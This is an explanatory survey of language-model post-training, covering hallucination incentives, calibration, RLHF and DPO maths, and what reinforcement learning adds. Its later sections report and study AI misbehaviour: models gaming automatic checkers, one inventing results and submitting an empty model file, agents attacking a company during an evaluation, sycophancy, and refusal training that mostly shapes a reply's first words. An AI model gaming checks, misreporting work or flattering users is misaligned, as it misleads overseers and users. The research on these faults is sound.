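Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They give the example of a system that looks up answers in a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it can't answer most of what people ask. Post-training can teach a model to abstain more often, but the theorems don't quantify how many good answers it would lose as a result.

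Search can put the needed fact into the prompt, where the model can copy it. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to contradict a document it has been given, because a checker could compare the answer with the document and reject any mismatch. Models still contradict documents, even when told to use nothing else. And if nobody has published a person's birthday, search can't find it, so the model again has to guess or abstain.

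### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Post-training aims to reduce hallucination, but developers also compare models by accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. A model whose best guess has a 30% chance of being correct therefore scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and zero by abstaining. If a wrong answer scores −1 instead of zero, guessing averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, so abstaining is better.

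Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives a little credit but may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

Results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show how scoring by accuracy alone can favour the worse model. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. O4-mini has the higher accuracy, but if each error loses a point, it scores −56 out of 100 and GPT-5-mini scores −5. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports an earlier run in which the accuracies were closer, at 24% for o4-mini and 22% for GPT-5-mini, with a similar gap in errors (75% and 26%).

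Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics, in which each question states how the test will score errors and abstentions. If an error costs L points and an abstention earns zero, an answer with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p)L on average. Answering is worthwhile only if p is above the threshold

t = L / (1 + L)

| Cost of an error (L) | Threshold (t) | Average score when 30% sure | Average score when 80% sure |
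|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.0 | −1.0 |

A test can create the same incentive by giving t points for abstaining and none for an error. Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea from school exams. The new suggestion is to tell the model what the penalties are, and to do so in the main benchmarks instead of in separate hallucination tests that few developers compete on.

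### The SimpleQA experiment

To see whether open rubrics would encourage developers to reduce hallucination, Kalai and colleagues tried a simple remedy on four frontier models in February 2026. The model answers a question twice and judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. The table shows the results on SimpleQA without a stated rubric. The error rates were calculated by subtraction from the published scores.

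| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct with remedy | Wrong with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The remedy cut errors for every model, by two thirds or more for three of them, but it also lowered accuracy, so a developer judged on accuracy would leave it out. When the prompt stated a penalty equivalent to one point per error, the remedy raised every model's score, for example from 0.18 to 0.30 for GPT-5 and from 0.14 to 0.17 for Claude.

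The remedy also raised scores slightly when the model was told that errors carried no penalty, but it worked slightly differently. Abstaining would have been pointless under that rubric, so the model chose the better of its two answers instead. With a one-point penalty, the remedy improved scores even when the model was not told about the penalty. Caution is therefore worthwhile mostly because of the penalty itself.

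Stating the penalty has a different benefit because the models adapt to it. Without the remedy, Grok 4 scored 0.02 under an unstated one-point penalty and 0.22 under a stated one. But the models did not adapt enough. At penalties of three and nine points, all four scored below zero without the remedy, so they would have done better by never answering.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold. A hospital or an airline could include one in its standing instructions to the model, but would first have to test whether the model follows it.

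*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects that the approach assumes a model can detect its own uncertainty, and that better incentives cannot create this ability. The experiment partly answers this objection, because comparing two answers removed many errors, which means the models' outputs contain usable signs of uncertainty. But the comparison can't catch a mistake that a model repeats in both answers, and Claude was still wrong on 20% of the questions.

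According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), even a well-calibrated model may have to abstain so often that it stops being useful. Suppose a model is 70% sure of every answer and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so a user who can accept an error rate of only 5% would have to reject every answer. Abstention works only if the model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

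It is also unclear how much of the problem comes from incentives. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues identify two causes, missing knowledge and a reward for answering anyway, but do not separate their effects by experiment. If missing knowledge is the main cause, new scoring rules would produce more abstentions but few additional correct answers.

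### What post-training does to calibration

In 2023 OpenAI published calibration curves for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The pretrained model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but the match was clearly worse after reinforcement learning.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured the same effect in six open-weight models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They took the probabilities each model gave to the four options in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They then sorted these probabilities into ten bands and averaged the gap between confidence and the share correct, giving more weight to fuller bands. The averages over the six models are:

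| Version | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.1% | 6.2 points |
| Post-trained, plain prompt | 71.8% | 19.3 points |
| Post-trained, chat format | 72.9% | 22.0 points |

Post-training made the models a little more accurate but much less well calibrated. In the chat format, calibration error rose from 5.7 to 10.9 points for the larger Llama model, but from 6.2 to 42.1 for the smaller Gemma. This is partly because the models gave an answer higher confidence when the chat format presented it as their own than when it appeared in the user's message. The difference averaged 16 to 27 points, depending on how the researchers asked for the confidence. Moving the answer into the user's message therefore improves calibration without retraining.

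*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes the decline to developers measuring and optimising for accuracy while mostly ignoring calibration. Post-training can also teach a model to adjust its confidence to agree with the user.

These findings fit the theory less well than they can seem to. Kalai and Vempala take the GPT-4 curves as a sign that post-training trades calibration for fewer hallucinations, although they note that the curves measure a different kind of calibration from theirs. In their theory, a calibrated model generates statements roughly as often as its source does, but someone relying on an answer needs to know whether the model's confidence in it is justified. A model that abstains whenever it is unsure departs from its source, but its confidence could still be accurate. The theorems don't imply that developers must accept the overconfidence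 that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured.

### Error rates in late 2026

The newest models hallucinate less than their predecessors, but the published rates are hard to compare. Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience test measures factual recall and hallucination on a scale from −100 to 100. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the best score on the current version, 54. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that the model's 4.2% rate is the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. Such a percentage is hard to interpret without knowing its denominator. If a model answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly, gets 4 wrong and declines to answer 36, its error rate is 4% of all questions but 10% of the 40 it did not answer correctly.

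UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* summarises an analysis, reported by *Nature*, that tested 20 models with prompts from older studies and found that the newer models almost never cited nonexistent sources. The analysis was a blog post and was not peer reviewed. Its result fits the view that the statistics of prediction don't make such errors inevitable. Fabricated references in scientific papers have nevertheless increased since 2023, probably because more people use language models, including older ones. Voss reports a similar rise in American courts, where a public tracker had counted 1,598 cases with AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from about 200 a year earlier.

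Web search makes models much more accurate on questions whose answers are online. In March 2025 OpenAI reported that a version of GPT-4o with web search answered 90% of SimpleQA questions correctly, compared with about 38% for GPT-4o without it. This comparison is weak evidence of accuracy on questions about private records or unpublished facts, which a search engine cannot find.

An update can also make a model less accurate. OpenAI replaced the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, GPT-6 Luna, on 29 October 2026 to make its answers shorter and less flattering. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports from OpenAI's safety document that the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of the company's measures, though fewer than the August model, GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI showed these error rates only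 in a chart, without stating the figures. A company that tested the model in mid-October would have needed to retest it two weeks later to know how often it was wrong.

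## How fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change the model

If half the texts on some subject repeat a misconception, a well-trained base model will repeat it about half the time. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) uses a similar example to explain why developers keep training models after pretraining, because they want a model that can describe the misconception without asserting it. Post-training changes which of its many possible replies a model usually writes.

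### Imitating chosen replies

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining but trains the model on different text. Each example is a prompt x and a good reply y, and the loss usually includes only the reply's tokens.

Suppose a base model gives "Lima" a probability of only 0.2 after "What is the capital of Peru?", because one question often follows another in its training text. Fine-tuning on this question and its answer raises the probability of "Lima". Examples about other subjects also help, because they strengthen whatever in the network favours answering over listing more questions. These examples don't need to teach the model any capital cities, because it learned those in pretraining.

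Someone has to write or select every demonstration, and a demonstration, unlike a comparison, does not show which other replies would have been worse. Rafailov and colleagues add that people's relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

### Turning comparisons into a reward

In RLHF, the fine-tuned model writes two or more replies to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. The developers then train a reward model, often a copy of the fine-tuned model with a new last layer that outputs a single number r. The Bradley-Terry formula links these numbers to people's choices:

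P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

This is a softmax over two scores. If A has a reward of 3 and B has 1, the formula predicts that people will choose A 88% of the time. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual choice, so it is 0.13 if the person chose A and 2.13 if they chose B.

Rewards of 103 and 101 would give the same 88%, because the formula uses only the difference between them. A reward therefore has no meaning by itself, and a reward model can rank two bad replies correctly without indicating that both are bad. The formula also puts all replies on one scale. If half the judges always prefer short replies and the other half always prefer long ones, short and long replies get equal rewards, just as they would if no judge cared about length.

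In the last step, training looks for a model π that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the model before this step and β sets the price of moving away from it. The KL term is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the replies that the new model gives. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the model from giving the same high-scoring reply every time.

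Suppose there are two possible answers to a prompt. The starting model gives them with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the second has 2 more reward. With β = 1, the best choice is a compromise:

| Probability of the second answer | Average extra reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (no change) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.30 | −0.30 |

At the best compromise, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot raise the total. This requires r − β log(π/π_ref) to be the same for every answer, and solving for π gives

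π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. With β = 1, an extra reward of 2 multiplies the second answer's odds by e², or 7.4, which takes its probability from 0.1 to 0.45. With β = 0.5, it multiplies them by e⁴, or 55, and the probability becomes 0.86.

An answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero, whatever its reward. Softmax never produces an exact zero, but very small probabilities are also hard to raise. An answer that starts at one in a billion reaches a probability of about one half only if its reward exceeds that of the alternatives by 20.7β.

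### InstructGPT and the methods that followed

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied all of these steps to GPT-3 at OpenAI. Forty contractors supplied the human judgements. The team used about 13,000 prompts for demonstrations, 33,000 for comparisons and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. The contractors preferred replies from a 1.3-billion-parameter version of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's replies 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included worked examples.

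InstructGPT also followed instructions about computer code and in languages other than English, although both were very rare in the fine-tuning data. This suggests the contractors mostly taught it when to use abilities it already had. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some public tests, including French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these declines by mixing pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning.

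Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, reaches the same optimum without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula for π to get the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Calculating Z(x) would mean summing over every possible reply. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, and Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. That leaves a loss that depends only on the model's own probabilities:

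L = −log σ(β log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)))

Here y_w is the reply the person chose, y_l is the one they rejected, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). In the two-answer example with β = 0.5, suppose training has raised the second answer's probability from 0.1 to 0.2. The model then implicitly predicts that people prefer this answer 60% of the time. If they actually prefer it 88% of the time, the loss keeps falling until the answer's probability reaches 0.86, the same value as before. DPO needs no new samples during training, so it is simpler and takes less compute. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, it matched or beat the older method on summaries and single-turn dialogue.

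A language model can also replace the human judge. In 2022 Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which a model compares two replies according to written principles, and those comparisons train the reward model. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek's engineers used AI judgements in training R1. They had DeepSeek-V3 judge each pair of replies four times, with the replies in random order in case it favoured one because of its position. They kept only pairs with a clear difference in score, and balanced the lengths of the preferred and rejected replies. This produced 66,000 pairs.

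### Rewards that software can check

In mathematics and programming, ordinary software can often check whether an answer is right by comparing it with a known result or running tests. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls training on rewards from such checks the dominant approach for reasoning models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that these rewards are often less noisy than those developers estimate from human comparisons, but the model may rarely earn them. A check also usually captures only a narrow part of quality, so developers still need human preferences for work such as writing.

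Guo and colleagues applied this method directly to DeepSeek-V3's base model, with no fine-tuning first. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. Software gave each a reward for correctness and for using the required format, and the training algorithm, GRPO, compared it with the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training then raises the probability of answers with a positive A and lowers that of the others. If the reward depends only on correctness and 4 of the 16 answers are right, A is 1.73 for each right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. If only one answer is right, its A is 3.87.

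The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, produced about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 training steps. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try other methods, although it was not directly rewarded for either. It also mixed English and Chinese in the same answer and did poorly at general writing.

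Training for DeepSeek-R1, the version for users, therefore started again from the base model and alternated fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the second round of fine-tuning used about 800,000 examples, including the best of the model's own answers. The table gives percentage scores after each stage.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | Explicit instructions (IF-Eval) | Preferred replies (AlpacaEval 2.0) | Short factual questions (SimpleQA) |
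|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, for comparison | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 | 30.3 |
| Fine-tuning on thousands of examples | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 | 17.8 |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 | 28.2 |
| Fine-tuning on a broad mixture | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 | 24.9 |
| Reinforcement learning with preferences added | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 | 30.1 |

The later stages greatly changed how well the model followed instructions and how much evaluators liked its replies, but its final score on factual questions was the same as R1-Zero's. In the last stage, the engineers used preference rewards for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because the model learned to exploit them when trained with them for longer.

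DeepSeek's account of how it trained R1 is unusually full. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* describes it as rare for an AI company to let outside scientists examine its models for publication in *Nature*, as DeepSeek did. But DeepSeek released only samples of its training data, and R1 is no longer its latest model. OpenAI has said that it trains its reasoning models by reinforcement learning, and Anthropic has published the principles it uses for Claude. Neither has described the training of its leading models in comparable detail, so outsiders do not know what mixture of these methods produced them.

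### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

The formula for the optimum does little to answer this question for R1-Zero, even though it only multiplies probabilities that the starting model already had. Guo and colleagues set β to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps. Applied literally, the formula would then let one extra point of reward multiply an answer's odds by e¹⁰⁰⁰, so it would hardly restrict how far training could shift the model's probabilities.

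Sampling is the tighter limit. Cai, Fang and colleagues point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) that the model learns nothing from a question if every answer in a group fails, because every reward then equals the group's mean and every A is zero. If the model gets a question right 1% of the time, it has a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. At 0.01%, the chance is 0.16%.

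Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, measured what this kind of training adds by giving models many attempts. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that it solves with probability p on each attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose training raises a model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt (pass@1) from 2% to 50%. Its chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 independent attempts (pass@256) was already 99.4%, so it can barely rise. If training instead enabled the model to solve a problem it previously could not, both would rise.

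In one experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

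The model became far more likely to solve a problem on its first attempt, but the range of problems it could solve at all shrank slightly. Other models and tasks showed the same pattern. On AIME 2024, a trained version of this model solved 19 of the 30 problems, while the base model solved those 19 and four more. One likely reason is that training concentrates probability on methods that often work, so a rare method that a few problems need can disappear. Raising the trained model's temperature to restore variety did not close the gap.

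A model given many attempts can also reach the right answer by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest problems. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and for five of six on AIME. The result also held for programming, where a guess would almost never pass all the tests.

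Distillation, here meaning fine-tuning a model on a stronger model's written reasoning, raised the whole pass@k curve. New ability therefore does not depend on whether developers use reinforcement learning or fine-tuning. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that researchers should instead ask whether training expands the set of behaviors a model can produce, since either method can simply make existing behaviors more or less likely.

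These runs were short, which is the strongest objection to drawing a general conclusion from them. The 450 steps used fewer than a tenth as many answers as R1-Zero's training, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether more training would change the result. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites a 2025 paper, *ProRL*, as arguing that prolonged training can make a model able to solve some problems that the base model could not solve even with extensive sampling. This is evidence of a practical gain, but it can't show that the base model's chance was zero, because a solution with a probability of one in a million will almost certainly be missing from a few hundred samples.

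A solution that the base model fails to find in 256 attempts may still consist entirely of steps it knows. A model that picks the right step half the time solves a 20-step problem about once in a million attempts, but at 95% per step it succeeds 36% of the time. This improvement can look like a new ability, as in the many-step tasks that Sinha and colleagues considered. Reinforcement learning on shorter problems could bring it about by making the model more likely to choose the right steps from those it already knew.

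Experiments with controlled training data support this possibility. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Yuan and colleagues taught models two functions, f and g, but withheld the combination f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning then taught the models to combine functions, including in new settings. In Qu's own tests on three small models, models that performed each operation reliably could still fail to improve if they never produced a complete solution during training. A modest number of worked combinations helped them succeed occasionally, and reinforcement learning then brought large gains.

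*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) controlled its models' pretraining data and found that reinforcement learning improved pass@128 only on tasks that were difficult for the model but not beyond its ability, and only if pretraining had left room for improvement.

Cai and colleagues tried to train models to solve harder problems. In each of three rounds, they chose 20 problems near or just beyond the limit of what a model could solve in 256 attempts, fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions, and then applied reinforcement learning. Averaged over five models, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points, while the guided version raised it by 9.8. The teacher's solutions gave the model outside information, so the result does not show that rewards alone could produce this gain.

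Qu concludes that no single answer settles the dispute, because the result depends on the base model and the task. If the model already produces complete solutions in a feasible number of samples, training mainly makes them more frequent. If it can perform the steps but rarely combines them, training can teach it to do so once some attempts succeed. If it can't perform the steps, it has to be trained on other data first. This conclusion fits the evidence better than either general claim, though Qu's experiments used small models and synthetic tasks. Nobody outside the leading companies can check which case applies to those companies' largest training runs.

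### How far pretraining still shapes the finished model

Where training only amplifies what the base model already does, an evaluator could learn much about the finished model by sampling the base model many times. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to models saved early in pretraining and found that those with higher pass@k beforehand generally had higher pass@k afterwards. Weaknesses caused by gaps in the pretraining text would also persist, which would help explain why OpenAI's o1 still did better on ciphers when the answer was probable text.

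If further training teaches a model to combine steps in new ways, the model may succeed at tasks the base model failed. For example, an evaluator who found that a base model could not plan a long attack on a computer network would have to test it again after reinforcement learning. Pretraining would still matter, because it supplies the steps and determines which combinations the model produces often enough to be rewarded.

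Pass@1 usually matters more than pass@256 to people who rely on a model, since someone who can't recognise the right answer gains little from having it among 256. By that measure, reinforcement learning made Yue and colleagues' models much more useful, whatever its effect on their range, but they were still far from reliable. With each of the six algorithms they compared, the trained model's pass@1 remained over 40 points below the base model's pass@256 on new problems of the same kind.

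Post-training also leaves some probability on replies that developers wanted to remove. Suppose a base model gives a harmful reply 10% of the time, and the reward model scores it 2 points below the alternative. With β = 0.5, the optimum reduces its probability to 0.2%, which is still about 2,000 replies in a million. If a differently worded prompt raised the base model's probability of that reply to 50% and the rewards stayed the same, the final probability would be 1.8%, nine times as high.

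## Side effects of fine-tuning and human feedback

Post-training can fail to remove unwanted replies, and it can also create faults or make existing ones worse. Some of these faults arise because the reward doesn't fully match what developers want.

### When a higher reward means worse replies

A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, so it scores some bad replies too highly, and training then makes those replies more likely. Measuring the damage would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on this "gold" model's judgements. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

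One of their methods was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n replies and the software keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods the gold score first rose and then fell, although the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-n, the gold score followed the formula

gold score = d(α − βd)

where α and β are fitted constants and d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, which is log n − (n − 1)/n. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best of 6 replies has a gold score of 0.74, the best of 147 scores 1.00, and the best of 22,000 scores 0.75. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, then confirmed it at up to 60,000.

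Random error in the proxy explains part of this. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Half of any gain in the proxy score is then noise, but the gold score would still rise by the other half. Gao and colleagues conclude that the fall in the gold score must have another cause or come from a different kind of noise. For example, heavy optimisation may favour replies unlike any in the comparisons used to train the proxy, and the proxy's scores for such replies are unreliable.

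Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were almost useless. Penalising divergence from the starting model had the same effect as stopping early. The penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance from that model, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the possible gain in true quality:

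gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here M is the number of comparisons, K is the permitted KL divergence, p is the share of possible replies that suit a given prompt, and σ is the spread in quality. Once K is large, increasing pM from a thousand to a million raises the limit by only 38%. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing K in step with log(pM), because a larger K risks over-optimisation. Their experimental results, obtained with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, fitted this pattern closely.

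### Exploiting an automatic check

A model can also exploit software that checks its answers. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains and asked for a rule that explained which ones go east. A good rule might be that trains with a red car go east. Some models instead listed the eastbound trains by name, which satisfied a checker that tested only whether each train had the right label. To detect this, the researchers renamed the trains and checked the same answer again, since a real rule still works after the renaming but a list of names fails.

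The GPT-5 models and Olmo 3, which had been trained on checkable rewards, took this shortcut, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which had not, never did. More computation made the shortcut more common. GPT-5-mini took it 0, 32 and 84 times at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Because these models differ in many ways, Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of one model with different checkers. The copy with the weak checker increasingly used the shortcut, while the copy whose checker renamed the trains hardly used it. This is good evidence that the checker caused the behaviour, although only for one kind of puzzle.

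A model can also learn to exploit the errors of a language model that grades its outputs. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a weak grader, which agreed with a reference panel of models 76–82% of the time, with a strong one that agreed 92% of the time. The training reward and the panel's scores rose together with the strong grader, but with the weak one the panel's scores soon levelled off while the reward rose sharply. In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent learned to fill its outputs with complicated code that made the grader accept wrong answers, until the researchers added a check on style.

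Models sometimes complete a task by a shortcut instead of doing it honestly, which researchers call reward hacking. Its frequency varies greatly between tests. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models practical tasks that allowed such shortcuts. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's pretraining, had a rate of 0.6%, but reinforcement learning is not the only difference in their post-training. In one case, R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a model. Instead, it read the checker's code, invented plausible results and submitted an empty model file.

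*BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and classed 57.1% of runs by seven frontier agents as reward hacking. Prompts that stressed valid results reduced that share by only 6.2 percentage points. Thaman had more success changing the environment, for instance by removing access to files that contained answers. These changes cut exploits by 87.7% without reducing the number of tasks completed.

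Reward hacking can also do harm outside a test. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed to do this mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal answer keys.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them, even when they are wrong. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

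To see whether human feedback encouraged models to agree with users, the researchers labelled 15,000 pairs of replies with 23 features and calculated which features predicted people's choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though people also favoured truthful replies. No single feature had an effect of more than about 6 percentage points on the chance that people would prefer a reply.

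Optimisation can amplify a small preference. Suppose people choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal replies 56% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the agreeable reply's reward is 0.24 higher. If the starting model gives the two replies equal probability and the penalty β for departing from that model is 0.1, the optimal model gives the agreeable reply a probability of 92%.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. It scored a persuasive reply endorsing a misconception above a brief correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the false reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the false reply scored higher 45% of the time. The researchers had selected each false reply from 4,096 attempts, so typical false replies would probably outscore corrections less often. *From Preference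 Data to Personalization* (2026) adds that people's preference for validating replies is often strongest where agreement is appropriate.

OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it was sycophantic. The model flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

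OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive user results. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, and the trial was poorly suited to finding it, since an overly agreeable model tends to get good ratings. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests and said it would block a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the figures look good.

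Preference training may not be the main cause, however. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy after each stage of training in SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three models with published training recipes. The averages over the three models are:

| Kind of sycophancy | Base model | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
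| Abandoning a right answer when challenged | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Sharing the user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Flattering or excusing the user when giving advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Most of the increase in the last two rows came from supervised fine-tuning. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 points. OLMo 3's largest late increase, from 82% to 94% on opinions, came after a further stage of training on automatically checked rewards.

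The high starting rate on opinions is unsurprising, because a base model tends to continue in the voice of its prompt, which here contains an opinion. But the results don't entirely rule out human preferences as a cause of sycophancy. Developers take some fine-tuning examples from existing models, which may have learned sycophancy from preference training. Developers who want to reduce sycophancy should examine their fine-tuning examples as well as their reward models.

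### Less varied replies

Preference training can also make a model's replies more alike. Suppose a model starts out writing ten kinds of story equally often, and one kind gets 0.5 more reward than the others. With β = 0.1, the optimal model writes that kind 94% of the time, even though judges only slightly prefer it. The KL penalty slows this concentration but does not reward variety for its own sake.

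In 2023 Robert Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF produced much less varied replies than supervised fine-tuning, but helped models handle prompts unlike those in training. In 2025 Jiayi Zhang and colleagues traced part of this loss of variety to judges' preference for familiar-sounding text. They partly reversed it by asking the model for several replies with a probability for each, which made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied.

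Less variation may help a refund agent. But it also makes a model more likely to repeat a wrong answer, so asking the same question twice catches fewer errors.

### Safety training that affects mainly the first words

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. In 2024 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained models with their base versions and found that the probabilities differed mostly over the first few tokens of a reply. The chain rule suggests why:

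P(refusal) = P(opening words) × P(rest of the refusal | opening words)

Suppose a base model begins a reply with "I can't help" 5% of the time and, when it does, completes the refusal 95% of the time. Raising the first probability to 99% increases the refusal rate from about 5% to 94%, even if the probabilities of the later tokens stay the same. Training therefore gains little from changing those later tokens.

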